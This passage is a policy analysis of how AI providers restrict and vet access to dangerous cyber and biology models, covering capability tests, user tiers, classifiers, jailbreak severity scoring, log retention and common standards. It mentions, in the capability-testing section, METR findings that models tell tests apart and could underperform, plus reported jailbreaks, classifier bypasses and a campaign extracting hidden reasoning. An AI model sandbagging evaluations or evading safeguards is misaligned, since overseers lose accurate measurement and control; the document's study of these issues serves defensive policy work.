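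One proposed replacement is loss. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki proposed limits, based partly on loss, that no developer would cross until it could monitor its models better. The proposal concerns development, but a designer might be tempted to use loss for access restrictions too, because it reflects the progress a model gains from better algorithms.

A limit on loss works poorly as the sole trigger for restrictions. Kaplan (2026) objects in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss takes no account of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns to solve problems and write code. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, 0.904 and 0.902, but scored 127 and 149 on a general capability index, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss of 0.876 but scored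 only 137, so a limit on loss would have restricted it before the more capable o3. Loss is also hard to compare between companies. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi quotes Microsoft's score of 0.819, which is comparable with OpenAI's only because Microsoft had access to OpenAI's test data and splits text into the same units.

### Testing what a model can do, and what it adds

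A capability test measures the hazard more directly. Testers might ask a model to break into a simulated network and restrict access to the model if it succeeds often enough. Toh and Jain rank three measures from cheapest and least accurate to most expensive and most accurate: training compute, general benchmarks and tests of dangerous capabilities. They would rely mainly on the dangerous-capability tests to decide which models need the strictest access controls, and would use compute only to set a minimum level of control.

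The result of a capability test depends on how hard the testers try. In the hacking test of Claude Opus 5.5, the public safeguards completely hid the model's ability, so a provider could pass by testing the public version. A provider could also pass by giving the model too little time or too few tools. A standard therefore has to specify the time and tools allowed and require tests with the safeguards off.

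The model may also distort the result. *Notes* by METR, a US group that evaluates AI models, describe an experiment with 36 tests of capability and 19 of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend). Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because the setting looked fake. A model that recognises a capability test could score below its real ability, whether or not its developer wanted it to.

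A threshold based on performing dangerous tasks keeps its meaning as training gets cheaper, but the tasks become less useful as tests when they appear in models' training data or models begin to solve all of them. OpenAI says the benchmarks of GPT-3's time were largely exhausted by GPT-4. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that abilities useful for AI research are also getting harder to measure. Secret tasks stay useful for longer, and the US government keeps its cyber benchmark classified, but secrecy makes it hard for a provider to predict or dispute its result.

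An added-risk test compares what people achieve with the model and with the tools they already have. It helps show whether a restriction would make any difference, which neither compute nor a capability test can show. If a free tool already does the same thing, withholding the model protects few people. The most convincing version of the test is a randomised trial, but it is slow and expensive. Suppose 5% of participants complete a task with existing tools and the model raises that to 15%. Researchers would need about 140 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level.

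Restrictions based on how much a model adds to what is already on the market are weak because each release can raise the baseline. In a hypothetical case, a restriction applies to any model that raises the success rate on a harmful task by at least 10 percentage points. Five successive models could each add 8 points, taking the rate from 5% to 45%, without triggering it. A careless release by one company also makes the next company's model look safer. Measuring against the tools available on a fixed date prevents both problems, though the comparison becomes less realistic each year.

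It makes sense to use the measures at different stages. Regulators can easily use compute to decide which models must be tested, provided that they also require tests for small or distilled models that score highly on ordinary benchmarks. They can then use capability tests to decide whether to restrict access. Measuring added risk is most useful later, when a regulator has to judge whether the restriction still achieves anything.

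### Tiers of users

Once a model is restricted, someone has to decide who may still use it. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), written for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US non-profit, gives a detailed answer for specialised biology tools, which can help design vaccines but might also help make a virus more dangerous. It sets out four levels of risk. What a user must show depends on the tool's level and on whether the user wants to download it or only send it requests.

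| Risk level and example | To download the full model | To use it through an API |
|---|---|---|
| 1: predicts whether proteins will interact | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2: general model of protein or genome sequences, not validated in a laboratory | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3: designs variants of a gene-therapy virus that evade immunity | The same, with a reason for access | Identifiable, legitimate users |
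| 4: trained on genomes of high-risk pathogens and validated with new experiments | The same, with a specific project that needs the tool | The same, with a reason for access |

For tools above level 1, providing access through an API lowers the requirement by one step, because the host keeps control of the model. Fully assessing a tool's risk requires expertise in biological weapons, which many developers lack. To help them, the framework lists misuse scenarios for eight kinds of tool and three features that may justify a higher level: new experimental training data, the ability to produce designs unlike anything in nature, and predictions that work across many organisms. Developers can judge much of this before training.

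Each level of access adds checks to the one before. To qualify as an identifiable, legitimate user, a person confirms an email address or phone number and shows a link to a relevant institution or group. Where users must also have a reason for access, they go through a firmer identity check, such as a video call or an official document, and show some connection to the scientific community, such as publications. Where access is for a specific project, the developer also checks the plans, perhaps by looking at a grant or calling a colleague. Even these top-level checks are less demanding than those often used by companies that make DNA to order when a sequence resembles a pathogen's. Those companies may require a signature from the customer's biosafety officer.

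Carter and Butchello treat fair access and security as equally important. They warn that tests of legitimacy tend to favour established, wealthy institutions over new or poorer ones, particularly in the Global South. Their framework therefore accepts a reasonable explanation when the usual evidence is missing, and one of the experts they interviewed wanted a person to review applications instead of leaving them to automated checks. A hosted tool can also reach more people than a downloadable one, since users don't need powerful computers or the skill to run the code. The framework draws on interviews, six case studies and a workshop, so it is based on expert judgement rather than a measured reduction in misuse.

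*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes applying tiers one stage earlier, to training data. Most biological data would stay open at level 0. Level 4 would cover measurements of virus variants that spread more easily, cause worse disease or escape immunity better than known natural strains. For the most sensitive data, researchers would send their code to a secure computer and take away only results that had passed a check. Early experiments suggest that such limits can work, because leaving viral data out of the training of two biological models made them worse at tasks involving viruses. But further training on viral sequences improved one of them again. The proposal also covers only new data, because much of the existing data is already public.

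The two proposals differ most over discretion. NTI would let developers make good-faith judgements, while Bloomfield and colleagues want an independent board to set objective rules that bind private companies as well as government-funded scientists. They would also guarantee applicants a decision by a deadline and an appeal to a neutral body, citing US committees on genetic data whose decisions can take months and are difficult or impossible to appeal. Discretion helps unusual but honest applicants, but it also lets competing providers approve doubtful customers without openly breaking the standard. That is a good reason to combine firm minimum checks with an external process for granting exceptions.

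### Who is shut out

Access tiers based on nationality are easy to apply, but nationality is weak evidence of intent. Under the US directive of June 2026, a foreign engineer could lose access even if their company had good reason to have it, while a citizen planning an attack would pass the nationality check. Nationality can matter even without a formal restriction. Experts told Carter and Butchello that a platform run by the US government might be hard for some foreign scientists to use, and that others might withhold their names for fear of intimidation or funding cuts.

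If access depends on an employer, independent researchers and volunteers who maintain widely used software may have nobody to vouch for them. Wealth matters even when access is free, because a small hospital needs staff to apply and then act on the model's results. Bloomfield and colleagues propose that the US Congress fund shared secure computers so that small laboratories could comply.

These exclusions are unfair, and they also weaken security. People who defend obscure or poorly funded systems go without help, and their unmet demand gives any provider that breaks the restriction a ready market of honest customers.

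### When the restriction ends

A fixed expiry date is simple, and everyone can plan for it. In November 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed a comparable fixed delay for development, under which a company would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build its successor, according to *Anthropic відклала запуск нової моделі ШІ через питання безпеки*, a report in the Ukrainian outlet Fraza. But a date chosen in advance may come before defenders are ready or long after attackers have found another source.

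A known end date also undermines the threat of retaliation. In the earlier two-provider example, a defector gains 30 at once and loses 10 in each later quarter in which both providers would otherwise have kept the restriction. If providers value next quarter's profit at 97% of this quarter's and always detect defection, those losses are worth about 37 when four quarters follow but only about 28 when three do, so defecting becomes profitable. Each company can foresee this, so it has less reason to keep the restriction even before then. A fine can make up for the weaker threat if it applies until the last day.

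Regular reviews keep a restriction's end date uncertain. If the restriction has a 90% chance of surviving each quarter, the effective discount factor is about 0.87 (0.97 × 0.9), still above the 0.75 needed for restraint. The default when reviewers do nothing then matters a lot, because a restriction that continues automatically can stay in force through neglect after it is outdated, whereas if it lapses unless renewed, its supporters must produce evidence to keep it.

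Alternatively, the restriction can end once defenders have patched their systems. This best fits the purpose of giving them a head start, but "patched" needs a definition, such as repairs to a listed set of serious flaws at 95% of the hospitals in a programme. It also needs an independent judge, because a provider eager to sell widely would declare the work finished early, and one earning well from vetted access might never do so. Some hazards have no clear end point, since new software brings new flaws and a vaccine takes far longer to develop than a patch. An emergency can also be a reason to lift restrictions. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the limits on data about a pathogen during a serious outbreak, when sharing it quickly could save lives.

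Under any of these rules, a restriction can outlast its purpose. Once a comparable model is freely available, customers value vetted access less, and a provider that breaks the rule can argue that it added little danger. Suppose each company's quarterly profit from joint restraint falls from 100 to 92, while its profit when both sell freely stays at 90. The gain from defecting alone also shrinks, from 30 to 20, because some customers have already moved to the substitute. The discount factor needed to sustain restraint still rises from 0.75 to about 0.91, because each company now loses only 2 a quarter, rather than 10, if restraint ends. Regulators may also hesitate to punish a breach that seems harmless, and providers could then expect the same leniency over restrictions that still matter.

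A workable rule would expire after, say, six months unless an independent body found that the model still added a serious risk and that defenders still needed time. If an equivalent model appeared elsewhere, that would trigger an early review, which might open access to all defenders at once while keeping some checks against casual misuse. The first such review could be due in December 2026, based on Anthropic's forecast of when other companies would match Mythos.

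## What the common standard should require of providers

The effectiveness of a restriction that admits vetted users depends on how carefully each provider vets them and what it does afterwards. If the standard doesn't specify those details, a provider can win customers by checking less, and its rivals will find it hard to show that it broke any rule. The standard applies to a customer from the application form through to the closure of the account, if that becomes necessary.

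### Who qualifies now

OpenAI's Daybreak programme, formerly Trusted Access for Cyber, has two tiers above ordinary use. OpenAI describes Daybreak Blue as a tier for defensive work, such as analysing malware or confirming that a patch works, in which many of its general models refuse fewer requests. Daybreak Red covers penetration testing and writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw). It also includes models specialised in cybersecurity, although the newest, GPT-6 Cyber, requires additional approval.

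Anthropic's Project Glasswing works through partners that the company approves. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that in June the company also waited for US government approval before restoring Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations.

| | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red | Project Glasswing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can get access | Adults with a paid plan; organisations | Businesses and other organisations; a few individuals by exception | Partners approved by Anthropic |
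| Permitted work | Defence of systems the user may test | The same, plus penetration testing and exploit development | Defensive cybersecurity |
| What the applicant must show | Identity and intended use; individuals also need a hardware key | Stronger verification and access controls | Whatever Anthropic, and at times the government, asks for |

A freelance penetration tester with a spotless record can apply for Blue but not Red, while an employee of a large security company may get Red through their employer. Biometric Update notes that each company also decides for itself when to suspend a user. An applicant rejected by one provider can therefore try another.

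Access tiers are not equivalent across providers. Reduced refusals at OpenAI do not necessarily permit the same tasks as a level of Anthropic's separate verification programme. A common standard should define each tier by the tasks it permits and set the minimum evidence a user must show to qualify. Providers could still ask for more evidence.

### Checking identity and purpose

In November 2022, OpenAI stopped requiring developers to register their applications and relied on monitoring instead, according to the change log in its *Usage policies* (2026). By April 2025 it had started asking some organisations for a government identity document. Each document could verify only one organisation every 90 days, which makes it slower to open many accounts with the same passport. In IT Brew's *OpenAI's API verification for orgs a 'first step,' say analysts* (2025), Avivah Litan of the research company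 Gartner called the check a baby step, because criminals can hijack the account of somebody who has passed it.

An identity document also provides little information about an organisation. A provider needs to confirm that the organisation exists, that it does the work it describes and that the applicant may act for it. These checks take staff time. Some applicants never reach them because OpenAI does not offer Daybreak in every region.

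Other analysts have compared OpenAI's check with the know-your-customer (KYC) rules that financial companies follow to prevent money laundering. Efforts to stop money laundering have a discouraging record. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seized or froze less than 1% of illicit financial flows, and probably about 0.2%. Pol (2020), in *Anti-Money Laundering*, estimated that the system affects less than 0.1% of criminal finances and costs over a hundred times what authorities recover.

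Those figures understate the value of the checks, because they leave out crimes that never happened and investigations that used the banks' records. The costs also cover much more than establishing who a customer is. Still, a determined criminal can usually find a front company, a willing accomplice or a careless bank, and all three have equivalents in AI. AI providers have two advantages over banks. A provider can often read the request itself, while a bank sees a payment and has to guess what it is for. A trusted-access programme also has thousands of users where a large bank has millions, so it can look at each one more closely. However, a provider cannot take back a working exploit the way a bank can freeze money after a suspicious transfer.

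Providers also ask what the customer intends to do. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* asks organisations to describe their professional use, and states that OpenAI's measures will not prevent all misuse. Applicants who plan misuse will not disclose it, but their answers give the provider a stated purpose to compare with their later behaviour. OpenAI ties an organisation's approval to a named workspace or project and leaves the extra access switched off until an administrator enables it. If a project approved to scan the company's own code is used to probe someone else's network, the provider has grounds to act without proving criminal intent.

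This fails if the provider accepts a purpose as broad as "security research". It is also hard to apply to penetration testers, who legitimately attack other people's systems. The standard could require them to keep the owner's written permission and produce it on request.

### Securing the account

Vetting customers does little good if a thief can use their accounts. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that some recent misuse involved credentials stolen from business customers. The company finds this kind of misuse hard to detect without monitoring traffic.

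Since 1 October 2026, individuals on Daybreak have needed a physical security key to keep their access. The key holds a secret that nobody can copy onto another device, so a stolen password is not enough to sign in. OpenAI also turns off password sign-in and codes sent by email or text message for these accounts. Users must buy and look after the key themselves. According to OpenAI's troubleshooting guide, account recovery involves a 48-hour wait, and someone who loses every sign-in method and recovery key may lose the account permanently.

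The owner of a hardware key can still lend it to a friend, and hardware keys do not protect software that connects through an API key, a string of characters that anyone can copy. OpenAI therefore accepts API requests for GPT-6 Cyber only from network addresses on an approved list. A standard should require a similar restriction wherever software has access to the most dangerous tier, even though it will inconvenience customers whose addresses change.

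### Safeguards for each tier

After giving a user access, the provider has to decide which requests to answer. In July 2026, Anthropic published a detailed classification for Claude Fable 5. It covers the classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block dangerous ones.

| Category | Examples | Treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water supplies | Block |
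| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, exploit development, finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to known good users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
| Benign | Secure coding, installing patches, analysing logs | Allow, apart from mistakes |

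A common standard would matter most for the high-risk row, where the tasks are routine for professionals but dangerous when others do them. Even tasks in the prohibited row have legitimate users. Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly use techniques for evading detection, but it bans help with these techniques because attackers gain far more from it.

Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. The margin for Fable 5 was larger than for any earlier model. In June the company trained a new classifier that stopped a reported bypass in over 99% of cases but flagged ordinary coding and debugging more often. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* cites Anthropic's figure that the safeguards send users to a weaker model in under 5% of sessions. That figure is an average across all users, so it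 is a poor guide to how often security engineers are redirected.

A wide margin blocks many legitimate requests for each malicious one it stops, because malicious requests are rare. In an invented example, 1,000 of a million cybersecurity requests are malicious. A filter that catches 90% of them and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest stops 900 malicious requests and 9,990 legitimate ones. A stricter filter that catches 99% and wrongly blocks 5% stops 90 more malicious requests and 39,960 more legitimate ones, or 444 for each additional malicious request. The stricter filter is worth using if one of those 90 requests would have closed a hospital, but not if the attacker could get the same help elsewhere.

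If the standard sets only a minimum for blocking, a cautious provider has no reason to avoid refusing legitimate users. If it leaves the level of blocking to competition, providers will loosen their filters. Providers should therefore have to report both the harmful requests they let through and the legitimate ones they refuse, measured on the same undisclosed set of requests at each tier. They should then be able to refuse fewer borderline requests in verified tiers, where fewer users are malicious.

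### Measuring how badly a safeguard has failed

Anthropic suspects that no provider can currently make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks. If that is right, a regulator that punished every jailbreak would punish every provider. Rivals who heard of a jailbreak also could not tell whether the provider had made a minor mistake or had stopped trying to prevent jailbreaks, so they might retaliate against a company that had kept its commitments.

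In July, Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Software security already has a comparable scale for rating flaws. The draft scores each jailbreak on four criteria:

- *Capability gain*: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools already available.
- *Breadth*: how many different attacks or targets the same technique works on.
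- *Ease of weaponisation*: how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- *Discoverability*: how easily an attacker could find or obtain the technique.

The sum of the scores gives a level from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one before. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the result is CJS-0. Otherwise, assessors may raise the calculated level, for instance when a narrow technique has exposed a serious unknown flaw in widely used software, but they may not lower it. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives an example of CJS-4 in which a publicly shared prompt disables a model's safety behaviour across many kinds of attack.

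Anthropic's worked example uses Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a common piece of logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw at that time would have scored high on capability gain, assuming no other tool could find it. A jailbreak with the same result today scores zero, because every scanner now detects Log4Shell.

That moving baseline is sensible for deciding which fault to repair first, but it is a bad basis for penalties because one provider's careless release makes later failures look less serious. A test of added risk has the same problem. An enforcer should fix the baseline at the date the provider released the model, and exclude anything that reached the market through a breach of the standard.

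A jailbreak's severity also doesn't show how careful the provider was, because luck affects which companies suffer critical ones. The scale would be most useful for setting what a provider must do after a jailbreak is discovered, such as how soon it must notify the regulator and have a first repair in place. Anthropic has promised to start deploying preliminary measures immediately once it confirms a case in the most severe class. A common standard would need deadlines for the lower levels too, and it would need somebody other than the affected provider to assign the score, since the provider has an interest in a low one.

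### Keeping records

Some misuse can't be detected from a single request. An attacker may try hundreds of slight variations of a prompt until one works, or spread an espionage campaign over many sessions. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) gives these reasons for a rule, effective 9 June, that the company would keep requests to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the models' answers, for 30 days. The rule applied even to business customers that previously had zero data retention, under which the provider stores neither requests nor answers. Staff could read the material only through a controlled process, for example after an automated flag, and a tamper-proof log recorded each time they did.

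Many customers could not accept Anthropic's data retention requirement. Banks, hospitals and law firms hold information they are not allowed to leave with an outside company, and *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that Microsoft restricted its staff's use of the models. OpenAI saw an opportunity and on 19 August announced a system called Private Safety Processing, which *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (Axios, 2026) contrasted with Anthropic's policy. About two weeks later Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which would let customers keep the records in their own cloud storage.

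The order of events suggests that competition can lead a provider to loosen a safeguard within one summer, though customers were also complaining to Anthropic directly. The outcome may be an improvement if automated systems can find the same patterns without the provider keeping the text. In November, Anthropic's *Covered Models* still listed 30-day retention as the default, with a zero-retention option on the Fable models for eligible customers until the new system is ready.

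The two designs differ over who is notified of a suspected violation. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that OpenAI receives the violation's category and severity without seeing the text, and can use this to decide whether to act. Anthropic says its flags will go directly to the customer, whose staff investigate. This works well when someone has stolen the customer's login, but badly when the customer is the one misusing the model. Anthropic's filters on individual requests would still apply in that case.

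A standard could let customers choose where their records are stored, as long as serious alerts always reach the provider and customers cannot delete flagged records before someone has resolved the case. The standard should also have an exception for emergencies. OpenAI already reserves the right to withdraw zero retention from particular customers, after notifying them in writing, when it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. Keeping records means that customers pay storage fees and run the risk that the records will be stolen. A thirty-day retention period is also a compromise, since a patient attacker can spread the work over a longer period.

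### Detecting misuse and closing accounts

Records help only if the provider compares them across accounts. In July, OpenAI found a campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning, apparently to train a competing model. Infobae's *OpenAI endurece sus reglas para impedir que rivales entrenen modelos* (2026) reports 16,000 requests in two days from more than 4,000 accounts. That is an average of fewer than four requests per account, so a limit on individual accounts would not have caught the campaign. OpenAI later linked the activity to a group of more than 15,000 users. The standard should therefore require providers to search for connected accounts, although this takes more work than counting requests and will sometimes link innocent people to a campaign.

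A provider must be able to cut off access at once when it suspects serious misuse. The terms for Daybreak let OpenAI suspend or end a customer's access at its sole discretion and without a refund. OpenAI's general policies let customers appeal mistaken enforcement, but support staff cannot overturn a failed Daybreak verification or give details of the checks behind it. Companies have some reason to keep those details secret, since a full explanation would help impostors pass the checks.

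OpenAI discovered a technical fault in its own verification process, removed access from the affected Daybreak Blue accounts and apologised. It told those users to apply again under the current rules, with no guarantee of approval. Defenders who had done nothing wrong lost access because of the provider's error, possibly in the middle of an incident.

A fair clause would let the provider suspend access first but require it to give the general reason promptly and to have someone who took no part in the decision review it by a fixed date. Bloomfield and colleagues' proposal for biological data, which includes deadlines and neutral appeals, is a reasonable model. Suspension should normally cover only the restricted capability. For example, users who lose Daybreak approval because of their security settings keep their ordinary ChatGPT accounts.

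### Telling other providers

A user banned by one company can move to another, and an attacker can split a task between several companies so that each sees only a harmless part. Providers can prevent some of this by warning one another. After the July campaign, OpenAI shared its findings with governments and, through an industry group called the Frontier Model Forum, with other developers.

Sharing the names of suspended people raises serious privacy problems, while sharing the pattern of an attack raises few. The files kept for trusted access can include a person's nationality, employer and professional credentials, and a person suspected by one company would then be under suspicion at all of them. Suppose that five providers each wrongly suspend 1% of their honest users, independently. If every provider automatically copied the others' suspensions, an honest person with an account at all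 five would have a 4.9% chance of losing them all. The chance would be higher for a security researcher, whose normal work looks suspicious.

Scrambling the identifiers before sharing them is only a partial remedy, because passport numbers are short enough for someone to scramble every possible number and look for a match.

Providers should share technical signs of an attack freely, but share identities only after a human reviewer has confirmed serious misuse. A company that receives a name should do its own review of the account. The warning should expire, and if the original provider reverses its decision, it must notify every company that received the warning. Providers also need a legal basis for naming people, like the one the Patriot Act gives US banks to alert each other to suspected money laundering. Data-protection law would probably require different arrangements in Europe.

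### Rules for resellers

All of these checks can fail if an approved customer passes its access on to others. OpenAI forbids this for Daybreak. For its ordinary models, OpenAI has since 20 November 2026 required companies to get its review and approval before running a "model-access intermediary platform" or any other service that lets third parties use the models directly. An application that only uses a model to power its own features does not need approval for that reason alone.

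These intermediaries have become large. OpenRouter, for example, offers more than 400 models from over 80 providers through a single connection. In *OpenRouterの利用量が1年で20倍超 今も加速する「AI共通API」について私たちが知るべきこと*, the Japanese editor 一色 calculated from OpenRouter's published data that its weekly traffic grew about 23-fold in the year to September 2026. By default, OpenRouter chooses a host for each request based on price, availability and other factors, so customers may not know which company is handling their text.

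The intermediary may not know what its hosting companies do either. Between July and November, the security company Dragos planted unique links and login details in about two million prompts. Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* reports that people used them, which proved that somebody had read the prompts at hosting companies, including prompts marked for zero retention. OpenRouter, which says its own systems were not involved, dropped three hosts and is adopting the same test. Dragos was looking for theft from customers, but planted requests could also show whether a reseller applies the filters and identity checks it has promised.

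Approval by the developer has its own weakness, because the reseller may also be a competitor. In August, OpenAI told SpaceX that it would stop supplying models to Cursor, a coding tool SpaceX had bought, saying it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms. According to Business Today's *OpenAI reverses course, keeps GPT 6 models on SpaceX owned Grok Build*, the companies have since agreed on extra protections, and the tool, now called Grok Build, will keep the models. OpenAI may have been right to worry, because SpaceX develops rival models. But a developer with full discretion could cite safety to shut out a competitor, or set aside its doubts for a large enough customer.

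The standard should give resellers published criteria and a decision by a deadline. In return, a reseller would have to identify its customers as thoroughly as the developer does and give each one a separate identifier, so the developer can close one account without cutting off the others. It would also have to impose these duties on any company that resells from it. Small resellers may find this too expensive and leave the restricted tiers to larger ones. The hardest cases will be applications that count as ordinary products but forward almost anything a user types to the model, and the standard should judge those by what the user can get the model to do.

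## Getting competitors to adopt the same standard

Even a detailed standard achieves little until most providers follow it. Companies can adopt it voluntarily, but those that would gain the most from selling restricted capabilities have the least reason to do so. The standard therefore also needs backing from someone who can make refusal expensive, such as a large customer, an insurer or a court.

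### Who writes the standards

Several organisations could write a common access standard. They differ in who makes the decisions and how long the work takes.

| Organisation | Who decides | Typical time | Work that touches on access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Six member companies | Weeks to months | Shared warnings about threats; reports on testing and safeguards |
| NIST and CAISI | US government staff, after public comment | About 18 months for NIST's main AI framework | Draft guidance that lists limits on access as a possible safeguard |
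| ISO/IEC | National standards bodies, with one vote each | About three years | A general standard for managing AI risks |
| CEN-CENELEC | European national standards bodies, with weighted votes | Three years or more | Standards for high-risk uses, such as hiring |
| EU code of practice | Independent experts whom the European Commission appoints | About nine months | Vetted API access as one example of a safeguard |

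The Frontier Model Forum, which four AI companies founded in 2023, can adopt a shared standard fastest because only its members have to agree. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as members. SpaceX's AI business and all the smaller developers are outside it. The Forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, testified that fear of antitrust law had made members cautious about even discussing how to identify distillation, and that they had not discussed how to counter it. They would probably find it even harder to agree on which customers to refuse.

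The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Commerce Department, publishes drafts, takes comments and then decides the final text itself. It houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models. A January 2025 NIST draft on the misuse of powerful models lists limiting access as one of the safeguards a developer might use, but developers don't have to follow the draft.

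The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) develop AI standards together. A draft passes if two-thirds of the participating national bodies that vote approve it and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against. Their 2023 standard, ISO/IEC 42001, requires a company to have a process for managing AI risks. It lets the company decide which customers are too risky, so a provider could be certified and still sell a hacking model to anyone.

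CEN and CENELEC, their European counterparts, have more legal weight. A company that follows a standard the European Commission has formally accepted is presumed to comply with the part of EU law that the standard covers. In 2023, the Commission asked them to write standards for the AI Act by April 2025, but they missed the deadline.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closest to an access standard. About a thousand people and organisations took part in the drafting, but independent chairs settled the text without a vote. The code's examples of safeguards include limiting API access to vetted users, widening access gradually and holding back the weights at first. But providers can choose other safeguards, and the code doesn't define a vetted user. Most leading Western developers signed, but Meta refused and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety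 and security.

A three-year standards process is too slow for a restriction that may be meant to give defenders a head start of months. It makes more sense for a government body such as CAISI to publish a short first version quickly, and for the formal standards organisations to then turn the parts that work into a lasting standard.

### The White House Accord

In the United States, the most prominent voluntary agreement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general. Leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which belongs to SpaceX, signed it alongside the president. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) sets out the four layers of control that each company accepted:

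- Internal controls monitor models during training and use, including for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and prevent them from gaining unintended access to other systems.
- An internal team checks that the controls work and fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor assesses the same controls.
- An independent committee of the board oversees the work and receives reports from the internal team and the auditor.

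The Accord contains no penalties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that there is also no common auditor or testing method, so six auditors could test six companies in different ways and produce results that nobody could compare.

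The original text had no dates. After meeting the companies on 3 December, the White House announced that each would form its internal team, hire an auditor and publish a timetable for its technical controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and each company will aim to hold its first board committee review by then. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

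These commitments concern each company's control of its own models and include no common rule on who may use them. A signatory could complete all four layers on time and still sell its strongest hacking model to anyone with a credit card, if its internal standards allowed it.

The signatories also promised to meet regularly to develop standards, and those meetings could produce common tiers of access. But Amazon's founder and Microsoft's chief executive attended the signing without adding their names, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Amazon and Microsoft both sell other developers' models through their cloud services, so a rule that bound only the signatories might not reach those cloud customers.

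Even among the six companies, a promise without published results gives each one little reason to trust the others. In the earlier assurance example, a provider with five rivals had to be about 87% confident in each of them before it was better off restricting access.

### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

American chemical companies tried a voluntary programme without penalties after a 1984 gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The US industry's trade association responded to the leak in 1988 with Responsible Care, a set of principles and management codes that every member had to accept. For years the association neither required outside inspections nor expelled members for breaking the codes.

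*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) used official data on toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996 to compare members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme, with other chemical companies. Companies that polluted more than others in their sector were more likely to join. After the programme began, members reduced their emissions more slowly than non-members did. It concluded that some companies had joined for the reputation without doing the work.

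Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) later found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme. But in a separate study, they found that members had far fewer accidents. One explanation is that an explosion destroys the company's own plant, while its neighbours bear most of the harm from pollution. A voluntary standard may therefore work for risks that AI providers bear themselves, such as the theft of their weights, but fail for risks that fall mostly on others, such as criminal misuse of their models. The association has since required members to get outside certification.

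### Buyers and insurers

A large buyer can make a voluntary standard a condition of its contracts. The market for synthetic DNA shows how this might work. Since 2009, a group of DNA manufacturers has followed a common protocol for checking customers and comparing their orders with the sequences of dangerous pathogens. A manufacturer that skips these checks can charge less and deliver sooner.

In 2024, the US government announced that researchers with federal funding would have to buy synthetic DNA from companies that screen their orders. A presidential order in May 2025 called for the rule to be revised before it had fully taken effect. The government can introduce purchasing rules quickly and withdraw them easily because neither step requires a new law.

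The protocol was also weaker in practice than its rules implied. In a 2024 test, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 sent them. A buyer that relies on a supplier's own assurance may therefore pay extra for poor screening.

Legislators have since moved towards making screening compulsory. The European Commission proposed this in December 2025 as part of a biotechnology law, and two US senators introduced a bill in early 2026 that would have the Commerce Department regulate the suppliers. Unlike a condition on public funding, a mandatory rule also covers sales to private buyers.

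OpenAI has proposed using government purchases in a similar way for AI. Its suggested federal framework includes a procurement gate, which would make government contracts conditional on meeting the framework's requirements. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objects that the gate, like the plan's audits and risk evaluations, relies on earlier steps that OpenAI did not spell out. The gate would also have little effect on a provider that sells little to government. A lone defector gained 30 in the earlier two-provider example, so exclusion from public contracts would deter it only if those contracts were worth more than 30 to it.

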